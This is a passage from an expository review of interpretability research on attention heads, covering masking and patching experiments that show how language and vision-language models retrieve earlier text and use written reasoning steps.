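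Solving a problem in written steps requires more retrieval, because the model has to keep returning to the question and to its own earlier results. Wu and colleagues masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct while it solved school maths problems this way. Its accuracy fell from 45.1% to 22.1% with the top 50 retrieval heads masked and to 2.0% with the top 100. Masking 50 and 100 random heads lowered it to 34.4% and 21.3%. In one problem about the total cost of shorts, pants and shoes, the model with 100 retrieval heads masked got the price of the pants wrong and left out the shoes.

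When the model had to answer directly, without writing out its steps, masking hardly changed its accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers rely mainly on knowledge stored in the weights. On the maths problems, however, direct answers were under 3% accurate even with no heads masked, so masking could hardly lower the accuracy. The result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is more informative. Accuracy stayed between 54 and 57% whether Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads, random heads or none.

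The copy score also misses some heads that matter for written reasoning. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, hid a sentence in one language and had the model answer in another. They credited a head whenever the token it attended to most was a translation of the token the model was producing. They call high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads.

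In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the leading retrieval-transition heads are in middle layers, while the leading copy-scored heads are more concentrated near the final layer. For English, the top 15 heads of each kind have only two in common. Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads of each kind in Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote out its reasoning, with the question and the answer in the same language. Masking retrieval-transition heads lowered average accuracy on two reasoning tests by 37.3 percentage points, compared with 19.5 for copy-scored heads.

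The difference wasn't consistent across languages, and on one test masking copy-scored heads did more harm in Chinese. Masking retrieval-transition heads also made the models' language less coherent, so part of the loss may come from worse writing rather than worse retrieval. Still, the result suggests that the last few layers may not be the only place where a model draws on earlier text when it writes an argument.

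### Moving the effect of written steps into a direct answer

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tried to find the heads through which written steps affect the answer. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 maths word problems, once with written steps and once without. They took each head's output at each token of the written steps and inserted it into the run without steps, just after "The answer is".

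Patching single heads had little effect. Dura and colleagues then selected the best heads for different parts of speech, such as numbers and verbs, and patched them all together. This moved the model's predictions much closer to those it made after writing out the steps. Patching in outputs from another problem's steps also helped, but less, and random activations did not. The selected heads therefore seem to carry both some general information about how to proceed and details of the particular problem. Those details could include the answer itself, because the written steps may contain it.

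Ablation confirmed that these heads are important, but not that they are specific to written reasoning. With written steps, the model solved 21 of the 32 problems. It solved none after the researchers set the selected heads to zero, and 12 after they did the same to random heads. But zeroing the selected heads also reduced the number of plain equations solved from 11 to 3. Removing heads selected by their response to random activations left only four problems solved with written steps, so those heads were nearly as important for written reasoning as the chosen set. With one very small model and 32 problems, the study can't distinguish heads that retrieve earlier steps from heads that the model needs for arithmetic in general.

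### How one written answer sets up the next

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a written token guides the next retrieval. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images, a row of panels that each contained a shape and a letter. They asked, for example, for the letter inside every heart. The model lists the letters from left to right, so after each one it has to determine where to continue.

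The model has to recompute its progress at each token from the text it has already written. It can't keep a running record that every token updates and passes to the next, because each pass would move the record up at least one layer, and a long list would use up all 36 layers.

When there is only one answer to find, three groups of heads do most of the work:

1. Binding heads, in layers 15 to 21, match the word "heart" with the image and form a pointer to the right panel.
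2. Relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, move the pointer to the token where the answer will begin.
3. Gaze heads, in layers 19 to 34, use the pointer in their queries and fetch the letter from that panel.

When Gandikota and colleagues replaced only the queries of 32 gaze heads with those from another run, the model read the panel indicated in that run 74.0% of the time. The same change to random heads never had this effect. When they changed the pointer at the word for the shape but kept the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model kept its original answer 98.4% of the time. The gaze heads therefore fetch the letter, but earlier heads determine which panel it comes from.

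When the model answers with a list, the state at each comma records how far the model has got. To find out what form this record takes, the researchers copied the state at a comma from a run that had already answered from panels 2 and 4. They inserted it at the start of the answer for another image, where panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 matched the question.

| What the copied state carries | First panel the model should read |
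|---|---|
| "Two answers written" | 3 |
| "Panels 2 and 4 done" | 1 |
| "Done up to panel 4" | 6 |

The model read panel 6 in 98.4% of cases with the state from layer 20, but usually read panel 3 with states from layers 13 to 18. The comma therefore seems to hold a count before it holds a position.

The model gets the position from the last written letter. The researchers changed the image keys that the binding heads read at that letter, so that the letter appeared to be one panel further to the right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases, although the text and the rest of its input were unchanged. Changing the keys for random heads never had this effect. When the comma couldn't attend to the last letter, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases.

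Largely the same binding heads connect the question to the image at the start and then connect each written answer to the panel it came from. A written answer can thus become part of the input to the next retrieval, and the model can continue the list without running out of layers.

Even in this well-controlled case, blocking only the late gaze heads' access to the image would be misleading. The model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time, because tokens between the shape's name and the answer had also retrieved the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%. The main experiments also involve lists of letters, where the model uses each answer to find where to continue, but not as a premise for the next answer. They show how written text can direct retrieval, but a written argument may depend on its earlier steps in other ways.

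### Looking for the reason behind a retrieval

As a rule, a late head shows which item the model fetched, but the reason for fetching it lies in earlier computation or an earlier written step. Suppose a model reads "a = 3. b = a. c = b" and writes "b is 3, so c is 3". A late head might attend to the first "3" in the written answer and copy it. This identifies the source of the last token, but it doesn't show why the model read from there or whether it needed the written step.

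One test is to change the written step to "b is 5" and let the model continue. If the model answers "5", the step affected the result. If it still answers "3", it probably used the original statements or had already worked out the answer. To look for an upstream cause, one can use request-patching to insert a state from a prompt that asks about a different variable, and see whether the late head reads from a different position. Inspecting the head's attention in a single run can't replace either test.
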